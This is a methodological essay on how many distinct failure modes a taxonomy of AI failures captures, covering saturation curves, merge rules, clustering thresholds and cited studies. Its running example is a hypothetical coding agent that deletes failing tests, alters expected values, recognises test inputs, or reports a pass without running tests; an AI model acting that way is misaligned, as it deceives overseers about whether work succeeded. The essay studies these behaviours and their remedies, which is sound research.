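In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how saturation depends on the level of the taxonomy. They studied systems whose agents debate a question over several rounds, and built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates. It has six parent categories, such as failure to recover from an error, with 26 labels below them. Another 11 labels subdivide the three most common of the 26. They then drew ten random samples of the debates at each sample size and checked how much of the taxonomy each sample contained.

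| Debates sampled | Parent categories found | The 26 labels found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80.8% |
| 200 | 100% | 91.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% | 100% |

A team that read 50 debates would have found every parent category but would still lack five of the 26 labels. With 150, the number of traces that Cemri and colleagues read, it would lack between two and five. The missing labels are rare. Agents refuse to revise their positions in five of the 3,211 debates, and the label "sycophancy" applies to only one. A random sample of 2,000 debates would miss that one 38% of the time.

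A label's depth in the taxonomy matters less than its rarity. The 11 subdivisions are the narrowest labels, but they apparently turned up within 50 debates too, because they divide very common failures.

The curve shows how quickly a sample recovers a finished list. It has to reach 100% at 3,211 debates because the list came from those debates. The top level was even more certain to stop growing, because Pitre and colleagues chose its six parent categories before they sorted anything. The least common parent category occurs in 14% of the debates, so a sample of 50 debates would miss it about once in 2,000 tries.

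Two of their rules also shaped the bottom level. They told the language model that consolidated the labels not to keep "tiny one-off labels", which removes singletons, the main evidence of unseen classes. They also subdivided any label with more than 600 distinct entries. With a tenth of the data they would probably have subdivided none, and with ten times as much they would have subdivided many more. The number of narrow labels therefore depends partly on how much data they had, regardless of how many ways a debate can fail.

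In a better test, three annotators who had not seen the taxonomy described in their own words what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed debates. The researchers then looked for matching labels and found a parent category for 98.1% of the errors and a finer label for 93.4%, whereas the curve had reached 100% at the finer level. These figures still depend on what the researchers accepted as a match, but the test could at least have shown that the taxonomy was incomplete.

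### Are there only 8 to 20 kinds of failure?

Arbuzov and colleagues write that the number of distinct named failure modes is small at any given corpus size, typically 8 to 20. If so, a team with 20 classes could reasonably suppose that it had most of them.

They rest the range on three taxonomies. ErrorAtlas sorts over 10,000 failures, from 83 models on 35 datasets, into 17 categories. Work on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, uses 8 to 12. MWPES-300K covers 304,865 errors on mathematical word problems, and Arbuzov and colleagues put its categories at 15 to 20. From these they propose that the number of modes found after T failures in one domain is at most

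A + σ ln T,

until it reaches the domain's own ceiling. With A set to zero, ErrorAtlas gives σ = 17/ln(10,000), or about 1.85. If the real number stays close to this limit, ten times as many failures would bring about four new modes.

The three taxonomies don't show that growth. MWPES-300K has about 30 times as many failures as ErrorAtlas, so the formula allows it six more categories, but the two have roughly the same number. The taxonomies cover different subjects, so the comparison is loose. Still, we would expect the count to change this little with corpus size if failures come in a small, fixed number of kinds.

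We would expect the same if authors simply choose taxonomies short enough to use. A list of 15 categories fits in a figure and annotators can keep it in mind, while a list of 300 is hard to apply and even harder to publish. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has measured how much the taxonomist's choice of granularity affects these counts, and that their three totals are final counts rather than discovery curves.

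Two error types account for 86.35% of the failures on HumanEval, and AssertionErrors alone account for 63.64%. Python raises this error when a condition in a test is false, which on HumanEval generally means that the program gave a wrong answer. The category therefore combines different mistakes, such as a misread specification, a wrong formula and a forgotten special case.

Cemri and colleagues' work, which Arbuzov and colleagues also cite in support, shows how the pressure towards short lists can work. The annotators revised the list until they agreed, and agreement is easier with broad labels. In the debate study, annotators who used the taxonomy had an average overlap of 0.82 on parent categories and 0.73 on finer labels. A team that revises its categories until agreement is high will therefore tend to lose the fine distinctions first.

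Counts are also much higher where nobody needed a short list, as with Li and colleagues' 538 categories and the ProbeAgent team's 536 descriptions. Many of these may be paraphrases that software failed to merge, so they aren't reliable counts of failure modes either. But the 538 categories would reduce to 20 only if each failure appeared under about 27 of them on average.

Arbuzov and colleagues say they lack repeated samples of different sizes from one deployed system, with a count of the modes found in each. Pitre and colleagues' curve comes close, but it can't settle the question because they searched every sample for labels from an existing list. Separate teams would have to build new taxonomies from samples of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 failures, using the same written merge rule and no target number of classes. Even then, if every team found about 15 classes, the result wouldn't rule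 out either explanation.

A nested test would better separate the two explanations. A team would receive only the failures from one existing category, without being told so, and build a taxonomy under the same merge rule. If the category corresponds to one real failure mode, the team should find one class, or perhaps two. If the wish for a usable list determines the number, the team should find another 8 to 20. The merge rule could group two failures when the same fix prevents both, which the teams could check by applying the fix.

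Pitre and colleagues split each of their three largest labels into three or four. This is only weak evidence for the second outcome, because they were following their own rule that such labels must be split. On present evidence, the range of 8 to 20 describes the length of published lists better than the number of failures.

### Codes and meanings in interviews

Some qualitative researchers reject saturation as a standard, but others have measured when it occurs. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, used 60 in-depth interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria. They coded the transcripts six at a time and recorded every change to their codebook, the list of labels (codes) for the topics that came up. The first six interviews produced 73% of the codes they eventually used for the 30 interviews from Ghana, and the first twelve produced 92%. They concluded that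 saturation occurred within the first twelve interviews, and that the basic elements of the broadest themes were present after six.

In *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017) analysed 25 interviews about HIV care to find out whether identifying a topic is the same as understanding it. New topics stopped appearing after nine interviews (*code saturation*). It took between 16 and 24 interviews before no new aspects of those topics appeared (*meaning saturation*). Concrete topics needed fewer interviews than abstract ones.

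The same could happen with the coding agent. After interviewing nine engineers, a team might have the code "gaming the tests" and have stopped finding new codes. The tenth engineer might then mention that an agent can recognise the test inputs. Someone counting codes would treat this as a repeat, although it calls for a different fix.

None of these interview counts is a target for failure hypotheses. Both groups of interviewees were fairly uniform, whereas a lawyer and a security engineer may have few worries about an AI system in common. The percentages from Ghana are shares of what the full set of interviews produced, so they leave out anything that no interviewee raised. The percentages from the multi-agent debates have the same limitation. When a topic needs 24 of 25 interviews to saturate, only one interview is left to check that it has.

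### Categories that people see before they answer

A team that chooses the taxonomy's level after elicitation can change it later, because the hundred hypotheses stay the same and anyone can sort them again more finely. If people see the categories before they answer, the categories can change what they write, and sorting again can't recover the hypotheses they left out.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how much people notice when categories are missing. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs covered a car that fails to start, and the full version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belong to each branch.

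People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 of the 100 failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which together had received 39.0 from the first group. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8, but it rose only to 14.0. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and other engine branches, and assigned 22.7 to "all other problems" when the share should have been 61.1.

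So people left most of the missing failures out of their estimates and assigned their share to the remaining branches. Fischhoff and colleagues found the same insensitivity among experienced mechanics, even though they knew that cars have ignition systems.

The researchers also varied how they divided the branches. When they split one branch into two, people gave the two parts together more weight than they had given the whole. Fusing the two into one branch reduced that weight again. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects. Dividing a topic into more top-level branches can therefore make it seem more important, even when the tree contains the same causes.

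These participants divided failures among branches and did not list new ones, so the experiments don't measure how many hypotheses a checklist suppresses. But a person who believes that only 14 in 100 failures lie outside the tree has little reason to look for them. For the same reason, an "other" box at the end of a form probably helps little.

A risk taxonomy works naturally as a checklist. When MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced the risk repository, Neil Thompson, one of its lead researchers, called it "a comprehensive checklist" to use in looking for gaps in organisations' responses. If a team had shown experts the repository's 23 subdomains in August 2024, it would probably have collected hypotheses under headings that some of the experts would otherwise have forgotten. But it might have heard less about interactions between AI systems, which did not yet have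 a heading.

A prompt can give a language model the same kind of cue. When Pitre and colleagues asked a model to tag the failures in each debate, their prompt gave ten example labels, including "premature consensus" and "answer drift". Both became labels in the taxonomy, and premature consensus appears in about 60% of the failed debates. It may really be that common, but the prompt supplied the phrase before the model described any failure.

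Pitre and colleagues asked their human annotators for descriptions first and showed them the taxonomy afterwards. A team collecting failure hypotheses from experts or models can likewise start with an open question, show the categories in a second round, and record which hypotheses appeared only in that round.

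## When should two similar hypotheses count as one?

After choosing how detailed a taxonomy should be, researchers must still decide whether to merge many pairs of similar hypotheses, such as "the agent deletes a test" and "the agent skips a test". A merge rule settles these cases by stating what two hypotheses must share to count as one. This could be the cause of the failure, its trigger, the agent's behaviour, the harm, the test that would expose the failure, or the remedy that would prevent it.

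### Six rules applied to four hypotheses

The four hypotheses about the coding agent (deleting the failing tests, changing their expected values, recognising the test inputs, and reporting a pass without running the tests) describe only behaviour. A team therefore has to fill in the cause, the trigger and the remedy before it can apply most of the rules. One plausible set of assumptions gives these counts:

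| Shared property | Assumption | Classes | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training rewarded any reported pass | All four together | 1 |
| Trigger | The agent cheats when it can't fix the program, and skips the run when the tests are slow | Deleting, changing, recognising / reporting | 2 |
| Behaviour | Each act counts as written | Each alone | 4 |
| Harm | Faulty code reaches users | All four together | 1 |
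| Test | The team reruns the original tests, then tries new inputs | Deleting, changing, reporting / recognising | 2 |
| Remedy | Write-protected test files, hidden test inputs, and a test log that the agent can't edit | Deleting, changing / recognising / reporting | 3 |

If the program is faulty, rerunning the original tests from a clean copy would expose deleted tests, changed values and a false report. Code that recognises the test inputs would still pass, and would fail only on new inputs. The trigger rule and the test rule therefore both count two hypotheses, but they group the behaviours differently.

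The count depends on these assumptions. If the agent reports a pass because it lost track of which commands it ran, rather than because training rewarded such reports, the cause rule gives two classes instead of one.

A team can also count two hypotheses as one only if they share both a trigger and a test. Deleting and changing are the only pair that does, so this rule gives three classes. Extra conditions can split classes but never join them, so by the earlier proof they can lower coverage but not raise it.

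### Cause, harm and trigger

The argument for merging hypotheses by cause is that a developer who removes a cause prevents every failure that comes from it. If a reward for reported passes lies behind all four hypotheses, changing that reward could prevent all four failures, along with variants that nobody has listed. But the cause is hard to know, and for a failure that hasn't happened, it is itself a hypothesis. Even for AI incidents that have happened, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) note in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact causes, so they ask experts to infer the likely ones.

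Grouping hypotheses by harm suits people responsible for the consequences, such as an insurer or a manager who decides whether to deploy the agent. But failures that cause the same harm can need different fixes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) discusses two accidents with the same autonomous vehicle and similar injuries, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A taxonomy that records too little context might classify both as collisions caused by conditions unlike those in training.

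A trigger rule would count the two accidents separately, which helps anyone who has to build test scenarios. But the number of possible circumstances has no natural limit. "Close to a deadline", "after a failed build" and "when the user is impatient" could each open a new class for the same act, so the list might never saturate.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, treats an incident as a "variant" of a known one if it shares the same causative factors, produces similar harms and involves the same systems (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced the term to save labour, because if a facial recognition system at a checkpoint misidentifies thousands of people, editors can't process each case as a new incident.

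A variant gets its own number under the original incident, so a reader can count either incidents or individual events. A team could number its hypotheses the same way and keep the original statements, which ordinary merging often discards, so that a bad merge can be undone. The definition of a variant still leaves the editor to decide what counts as "similar harms", and it covers only incidents. McGregor and colleagues don't define variants for "issues", their separate tier for harms that have yet to occur or be detected, which is the closest match to elicited hypotheses.

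The database also merges reports about the same event. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four per incident. Merging reports is easier than merging hypotheses because news reports about one event usually share a date, a place and a company.

### Behaviour and test

Merging hypotheses by behaviour requires no theory of why the agent acts as it does. It suits monitoring, because a log can record whether the agent deleted a file. But the count depends heavily on the choice of verb, since "tampers with the test files" covers both deleting tests and changing their values.

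Grouping software failures by their visible behaviour can split one bug into several or merge several into one. In fuzzing, a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that crash it, and many of the crashes come from the same bug. Testers often group crashes by the last few function calls before the crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) gives an example in which one faulty function corrupts a piece of text and the program crashes two calls later. Comparing the last three calls correctly groups two crashes from this bug. Comparing five separates them, because different parts of the program called the faulty function. Comparing only two also merges them with crashes from a different faulty function. *FirmReBugger* (2026), which tests the software built into devices, describes a similar false merge, in which two separate memory errors corrupt the same variable.

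A test rule suits a team with a limited budget for evaluation. Each class needs one experiment, and the result bears on every hypothesis in the class. But a broad enough test merges all the hypotheses into one class. If the team ran its own new tests on every program the agent delivered, it could expose all four failures with one procedure and count them as one class. The rule also can't group slow social harms that no team can reproduce in a test.

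### Remedy

Engineers have used fixes to define what counts as one bug. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, what makes a bug distinct is subjective and has no easy answer, but two crashing inputs can be treated as the same bug if a single, suitably minimal fix stops both crashes. If the fix didn't have to be minimal, a developer could replace the whole program and declare that it had only one bug. When the researchers applied this standard to a real program, they found that one recorded change contained several fixes, and they split it by hand into five.

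The CVE Program, which coordinates public identifiers for software vulnerabilities, uses a similar idea. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, advise the organisations that assign identifiers to give separate ones to vulnerabilities that are "independently fixable". Conditions that depend on each other count as one. For instance, if a program writes past the end of its reserved memory only when a number grows too large for its storage, the two errors count as one vulnerability.

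These rules also cover cases of doubt, which few lists of AI risks do. An organisation that can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign them a single identifier. If it can't tell whether two products share the vulnerable code, it should assign separate identifiers. It may merge or split identifiers later, but must explain why it rejects any published one. Under the rules, the meaning of "independently fixable" is still a matter of judgment.

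The program hasn't always counted this way. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions*, an archived guide, split vulnerabilities that differed in bug type or software version and merged those that shared both. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016) then proposed replacing bug type with independent fixability. Changes to the current rules don't apply to identifiers already assigned, so a total over many years may include vulnerabilities counted under different rules.

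For the coding agent, the criteria "one remedy stops both" and "independently fixable" can give different counts. Write-protecting the test files stops the agent from both deleting tests and changing their values, so the two failures share a class in the table. But a team could also block deletion while still allowing edits, so the two are independently fixable, which raises the count to four. A much broader remedy, ignoring the agent's results and relying on the team's own hidden tests, would reduce the count to one.

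A remedy rule therefore needs a list of remedies, or at least a statement of how broad a remedy may be. With that, it is probably the best of the six rules for a team that wants to prevent failures, because the team can discover a false merge when it applies the fix and one of the failures continues. The rule is less useful to a manager who needs to know how bad the consequences could be, or to a team that doesn't yet know how to fix anything.

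### Why similarity does not produce classes

Many teams ask readers which hypotheses are similar instead of choosing a rule for grouping them. A rule based on one property automatically sorts hypotheses into classes if each hypothesis has exactly one value of that property. Similarity judgments don't automatically produce classes, because different pairs can be similar in different respects.

In the table, the hypothesis about deleting tests has the same trigger as the one about recognising test inputs, and the same test as the one about reporting a false pass. The recognising and reporting hypotheses share neither property. A reader who accepts either property as grounds for a match will therefore match deleting with both of the others, but won't match those two with each other. Matching is then *intransitive*, meaning that A can match B and B can match C while A does not match C. This can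 also happen when readers compare only one property but accept small differences, because small differences can add up to a large one.

There are two standard ways to turn such matches into classes. A *connected group* contains every item that a chain of matches can reach, so the three hypotheses form one class. In a *clique*, every pair has to match, so the three hypotheses form two classes, and someone has to decide whether deleting belongs with recognising or with reporting. Connected groups tend to produce false merges because they can join items that nobody considers similar, while cliques tend to miss merges because one missing match can keep an item out.

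The order in which hypotheses are processed can also change the count. Suppose a facilitator takes them one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing class. If the deleting hypothesis comes first, the other two match it, and the count is one. If the recognising hypothesis comes first, deleting joins its class, but reporting doesn't match recognising and starts its own class, so the count is two. Two of the six possible orders give one class, and the other four give two classes.

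The order of the answers also affects whether a team concludes that it has reached saturation. If the answers arrive in the order deleting, recognising, reporting, the last one counts as a repeat, but it counts as new if the first two are swapped. A team can detect this effect by shuffling the hypotheses and grouping them again several times, then reporting the range of counts.

Even if every class must be a clique, meaning that every pair in it matches, the count can still depend on the order of merging. Suppose four hypotheses form a chain in which A matches B, B matches C, and C matches D, but no other pair matches. If we join A and B first, we can then join C and D and get two classes, but if we join B and C first, A and D stay separate and we get three.

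### 1,368 product ideas

Kornish and Ulrich (2011) had to solve these problems for real lists in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*. They collected five separate sets of product and business ideas, 1,368 in total, from students in innovation courses. Each student worked alone and usually submitted five ideas. They wanted to know how many ideas were repeats and how many unique ideas the same kind of people could ever produce.

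For one set of 290 ideas, comparing every pair would take 41,905 judgments. Kornish and Ulrich instead gave each of 230 raters a list of about 80 ideas and asked them to group similar ideas, then to group identical or essentially identical ones. Most pairs appeared on several lists, about four on average. The raters used their own notion of similarity, because the researchers had found that asking separately about need, solution, market and function made the task too hard.

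The researchers used raters' votes instead of a merge rule. Two ideas counted as identical if at least 50% of the raters who saw both had grouped them as identical, or at least 70% under a stricter threshold. If four raters saw both ideas, two had to agree under the first threshold and three under the second. Some raters had very broad standards, and one put 49 ideas in a single "identical" group, which would have created 1,176 matching pairs. The researchers therefore discarded the largest 5% of these groups.

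Two ideas could each match a third without matching each other. At the 50% threshold, a chain of matches connected a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve, which Kornish and Ulrich call clearly different ideas. They therefore counted cliques, groups in which every idea matches every other, removing the largest first and choosing at random between cliques of equal size. This gave 252 unique ideas in that set of 290. Counting connected groups instead would have given 221, made up of 197 ideas with no match and 24 groups.

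To estimate the total number of unique ideas, T, they assumed that all of them are equally likely. The probability that a given idea is still missing after N submissions is then about e^(−N/T), so the expected number of unique ideas found is

u = T(1 − e^(−N/T)).

With N and u known, a computer can solve for T. Kornish and Ulrich publish these totals only for the 70% threshold. Putting their 50% counts into the same formula gives the last column of this table:

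| Set | Ideas (N) | Unique at 70% | Total at 70% | Unique at 50% | Total at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Ventures | 232 | 220 | 2,165 | 191 | 576 |
| Web-Based Products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 | 216 | 854 |
| New Products I | 290 | 271 | 2,115 | 252 | 1,008 |
| New Products II | 286 | 267 | 2,056 | 231 | 645 |
| Classroom Technologies | 311 | 271 | 1,103 | 216 | 399 |

For New Ventures, the lower threshold reduces the number of unique ideas by 13% and the estimated total by 73%. The estimated total falls more because it depends mainly on the number of repeats, which rises from 12 to 41. When repeats are rare, each additional one is strong evidence that the supply of ideas is limited.

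The published margins of error don't include the effect of changing the threshold. They account for chance in which ideas people submitted, but they are calculated as if the decisions about duplicates were correct. For New Ventures, the 95% interval at the 70% threshold is 1,205 to 3,704, while the total at the 50% threshold is 576. In all five sets, the total at 50% is below the interval at 70%.

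Two other assumptions matter much less. When Kornish and Ulrich allowed some ideas to be more likely than others, the total for New Ventures rose from 2,165 to 2,268. They also simulated people who never repeat themselves within their five ideas, and found almost no effect on the number of unique ideas. The choice between cliques and connected groups matters about as much as the threshold. For New Products I, using the 221 connected groups would reduce the total from 1,008 to about 508.

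Classroom Technologies is an even more extreme case, because its ideas all concern one setting. At the 50% threshold, 221 of its 311 ideas belong to connected groups of more than five. The set can therefore contain at most 119 connected groups, including single ideas, while counting by cliques gives 216 unique ideas.

Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas much more broadly, by product category. For New Ventures they found 69 categories and estimated a total of 82, so the list contained about 84% of the estimated categories, compared with about 10% of the estimated unique ideas at the 70% threshold.

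They conclude that redundancy in their data is low, which is fair if only near-identical ideas count as duplicates. But the result depends on the threshold. In Classroom Technologies, the share of ideas that add nothing new rises from 13% to 31% between the two thresholds. It is also unclear how far these figures apply to AI failure hypotheses, which may be much shorter than product descriptions and have fewer details to tell them apart.

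The study gives a reason not to treat repeats as waste. The students rated each other's ideas, and in five of ten statistical tests, ideas in larger groups of similar ideas received higher ratings. None of the tests significantly favoured the more unusual ideas. Spangher and colleagues, by contrast, found that rare prompt fragments were more useful on most of their benchmarks. Neither result settles whether common or rare failure hypotheses are more important, so a team that merges hypotheses should still record how often people mentioned each one.

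### The effect of ten merges

A few decisions can also change the estimates from the earlier example of 100 hypotheses. At the fine level, there were 80 classes, including 68 singletons and 8 doubletons. Suppose another reader decides that, in each of ten pairs of singletons, both hypotheses describe the same failure in different words.

Each of these merges removes two singletons and creates one doubleton. The list now has 70 classes, 48 singletons and 18 doubletons. Coverage rises from 32% to 52%. The Chao1 estimate is now

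70 + (48 × 47)/(2 × 19) ≈ 129,

down from about 333. A hundred hypotheses form 4,950 pairs, so the reader has changed the verdict on about 0.2% of them and reduced the estimated total by 61%.

The earliest merges have the largest effect. The first lowers the estimate from 333 to about 294, while the tenth lowers it by only about 10. The estimate also depends on which hypotheses the reader merges. If the ten singletons instead join classes that already have at least three members, the list again has 70 classes, but coverage rises only to 42% and Chao1 falls only to about 254. Anyone checking an estimate therefore needs to know which hypotheses the team merged, as well as the number of merges.

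None of this shows which reader is right. If the ten pairs are paraphrases under the intended rule, missed merges inflated the count of 333. If an engineer would need a different fix for each hypothesis, false merges made the count of 129 too low.

### Failures that fit more than one category

So far, each hypothesis has had one place in the classification. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied what happens when a failure fits several categories and the researcher has to pick one. The failures were wrong answers to school-level mathematical word problems, given by twelve language models in eleven languages. A model acting as judge looked for three kinds of failure in each answer:

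- *Compositional Collapse*, in which the model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it.
- *Reasoning Drift*, in which the early steps are correct but a later error spreads through the rest.
- *Format Instability*, in which the model breaks a required output format.

Failures with no evidence for any of these categories went into a residual category. Of the 1,546 failures, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift. To give each failure a single label, the software tested the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. Collapse was the most common category in every model when it was tested first, but when Beesetty tested Drift first, Drift became the most common in eleven of the twelve models.

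Across all six possible orders of the tests, Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures. The high figure includes every failure with any evidence of Collapse, and the low one includes only those with no evidence of anything else. The 50-point difference is the share of failures with evidence of both Collapse and something else. If a paper gave only one figure from this range, that figure would appear to describe the models, even though the order of the tests had largely determined it.

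A team that sorts hypotheses under headings can make the same mistake. Suppose its form lists "tampering with tests" before "false reporting", and people tick the first heading that fits. They would file a hypothesis that the agent deletes a test and then reports a full pass under tampering, and false reporting might appear to have one member or none. Reordering the headings could then change the number of singletons and the coverage. Beesetty recommends reversing the order to see whether the result changes, and reporting how many failures fit several categories.

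The study also tested whether people could apply the Collapse category consistently. Native speakers of the eleven languages reviewed 179 answers. They agreed with the judge on whether an answer was correct (Cohen's kappa of 0.932), but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer showed Collapse (0.093). Other native speakers then reviewed the wrong answers independently. The two groups agreed with each other at 0.659 on the 121 cases where both gave a definite answer, which suggests that the category is not too vague to use.

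Beesetty then gave the same judge model the exact instructions the people had received. On the 106 cases with definite labels, its agreement with the second group of people rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The original prompt had a broader definition, which also covered parts of a problem that the model had invented. Under that prompt, the judge had to look for every kind of failure in every answer, whereas people answered a single yes-or-no question after seeing an example. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

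Some of the disagreement came from the material, not the instructions. The judge found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of people did, but only 1.17 times as often outside one set of two problems. The Bengali and Chinese translations in that set were missing a clause, so a model could correctly solve the problem it was given and still miss the reference answer. Ambiguous hypotheses could similarly make readers disagree about which ones to merge, and a team would find them only by reading the pairs its readers disagree on.

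The 50.1% overlap comes from one taxonomy applied to a small set of mathematical problems, so it is weak evidence of how often AI failure hypotheses overlap. The improvement from better instructions is more likely to carry over, since it came from a clear definition, an example and a narrow question, all of which a team can add to any merge rule. But both groups saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading. Beesetty suggests repeating the exercise with a different example or none.

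## What does automated clustering do to the count?

A patient reader could check every pair in a list of 100 hypotheses against a merge rule. But 4,000 hypotheses form almost 8 million pairs, so teams with long lists use software to merge them. The software can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning, or run a clustering algorithm on them. It can also ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. All of these methods make mistakes, and on a long list even a very low error rate per pair can determine the count.

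### Embeddings and a similarity threshold

An *encoder* is a model that turns a text into an embedding, usually several hundred numbers long. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is their *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the embeddings. The score is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the two-number embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. The team then sets a similarity threshold and counts two texts as duplicates if their score is at or above it.

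The software usually works through the list in order and drops every text that matches an earlier one. It can compare each new text with all earlier texts, or only with those it has kept. Suppose the list contains texts A, B, C and D, in that order. B has a similarity of 0.75 to A, C and D each have a similarity of 0.85 to B, and every other pair scores below 0.7. If the software compares only with kept texts and the threshold is 0.8, it keeps A and B and drops C and D. If the team lowers the threshold to 0.7, the software drops B as a duplicate of A, but then keeps C and D because it no longer compares them with B. The count rises from two to three, although a lower threshold should merge more texts. This can't happen when the software compares each text with all earlier ones, because lowering the threshold then only adds matches.

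### Opposites, templates and different vocabulary

"The model refuses too often" and "the model refuses too rarely" are opposite failures, and fixing one can cause the other. But encoders learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and "often" and "rarely" appear in similar ones. Since the sentences differ in only that word, they tend to get a high similarity score. Putting them in one cluster would be a false merge under almost any deduplication rule except one based on topic.

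Shared templates cause false merges too. "The agent could harm users by deleting their files" and "the agent could harm users by publishing their files" share most of their words, but backups help only against the first. The software may also miss a merge when people describe the same failure in different words, as when a machine learning researcher writes "reward hacking" and a teacher writes "it gets full marks without doing the work".

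*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives examples of the last two errors from ideas for fitness products. Two people's suggestions to eat plenty of fruit, worded differently, had a similarity of only 0.37. A language model's suggestions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. Any threshold low enough to merge the fruit ideas would also merge the kettlebell with the jump rope, so no threshold handles both pairs correctly.

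If this pattern is common, software will count too many distinct hypotheses from people, whose wording varies, and too few from models, whose wording is uniform. A team that compares the two counts would then overestimate how many more distinct hypotheses the people produced.

In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested embeddings against the judgment of 12 engineers. They had a language model write variants of product ideas, such as a measuring cup for blind people. The engineers saw an original with two variants and chose the variant more similar to it. In the 233 cases where a majority chose one of the two, the embedding methods agreed with the engineers only 51% to 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

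A standard embedding agreed with the engineers 94% of the time when both variants changed the implementation but only one kept the core mechanism. Agreement fell to 3% when both variants kept the core mechanism and only one kept the implementation. Missing the difference would have produced agreement about half the time, so something must have pushed the scores in the wrong direction. The model may have reworded a variant more heavily when it had to keep everything else the same. If so, the embedding penalised new vocabulary more than new content, which leads to missed merges.

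Yang and colleagues built these cases to be difficult, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary lists. Their other experiment is closer to how a team checks for saturation. They started with a list of 40 ideas and had software choose, from 60 more, the ten that would add the most to it. Engineers rated the embedding method's choices 2.12 out of 5 for novelty. Yang and colleagues' own method, which has a language model split each idea into purpose, mechanism and implementation before comparing, chose ideas that scored 3.37. It also agreed with the engineers in 87% of the difficult cases, but those cases varied some of the same parts that the method separates, which probably favoured it.

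### How false matches alone create a plateau

Suppose that every hypothesis on a list is distinct, but that each pair matches falsely with probability p, independently of every other pair. If the software compares each new text with all earlier ones, the nth text counts as new only if it avoids a match with n − 1 others. The probability of this is (1 − p)^(n−1). Adding up these probabilities for N texts gives the expected count:

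[1 − (1 − p)^N] / p

This can never exceed 1/p. If p is 0.5%, the count stops at 200, no matter how many distinct hypotheses the team collects.

If the software compares each text only with those it has kept, there are fewer chances of a false match. After it has kept K texts, it keeps the next one with probability (1 − p)^K, or about e^(−pK). A count that grows at this rate reaches about

ln(1 + pN) / p

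after N texts. For 4,000 texts and p = 0.5%, this is ln(21)/0.005, or about 609.

| Distinct texts collected | Count when compared with all earlier texts | Count when compared only with kept texts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 81 |
| 500 | 184 | 251 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 358 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 480 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 609 |
| 8,000 | 200 | 743 |

The count in the middle column appears to saturate. After the first 1,000 texts, the next 7,000 distinct hypotheses add only one to it. The count in the right-hand column never completely flattens, but doubling the list adds at most about 139, so it also looks as if few new hypotheses remain.

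In this example, the software is right about 99.5% of pairs, yet every match it finds is false. Someone who checked 200 random pairs would expect one false match and might well conclude that the threshold works. But a list of 4,000 texts has so many pairs that each text is falsely matched with about 20 others. If the team counted connected groups instead, chains of false matches would almost certainly join all 4,000 texts into one class.

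When losses are small, the share of distinct hypotheses lost to false matches is about pN/2, where p is the false match rate per pair and N is the number of distinct hypotheses. To lose no more than 5% of 100 hypotheses, a team needs a false match rate of at most 1 in 1,000 pairs. For 4,000 hypotheses, the limit is 1 in 40,000. A threshold that works on a short list can therefore merge too many distinct hypotheses on a long one.

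The shape of the curve doesn't show whether the matches are false. When T = 1/p, the formula for comparisons with all earlier texts is almost identical to Kornish and Ulrich's formula for unique ideas, T(1 − e^(−N/T)). An unlimited supply of ideas with a false match rate of 0.5% therefore gives almost the same curve as perfect matching with 200 equally likely ideas.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that false matches are independent. They probably cluster, because hypotheses written to the same template tend to match each other. Suppose the 4,000 texts follow 200 templates, with 20 texts each, and the software matches every pair within a template. The rate of false matches is still just under 0.5%, but the count is 200, even when the software compares texts only with those it has kept. If instead all the false matches are among 283 texts that share one template, the rate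 is again about 0.5%, but 3,718 texts remain. The average rate of false matches is therefore not enough to correct a count.

### Two counts at a threshold of 0.8

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, such as ways of prompting models to make fewer factual errors. They listed the titles of all earlier ideas in the prompt and told the model not to repeat them. They then measured the similarity between ideas with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.8, which they chose by inspecting examples. About 5% of the ideas remained, or 200 out of 4,000.

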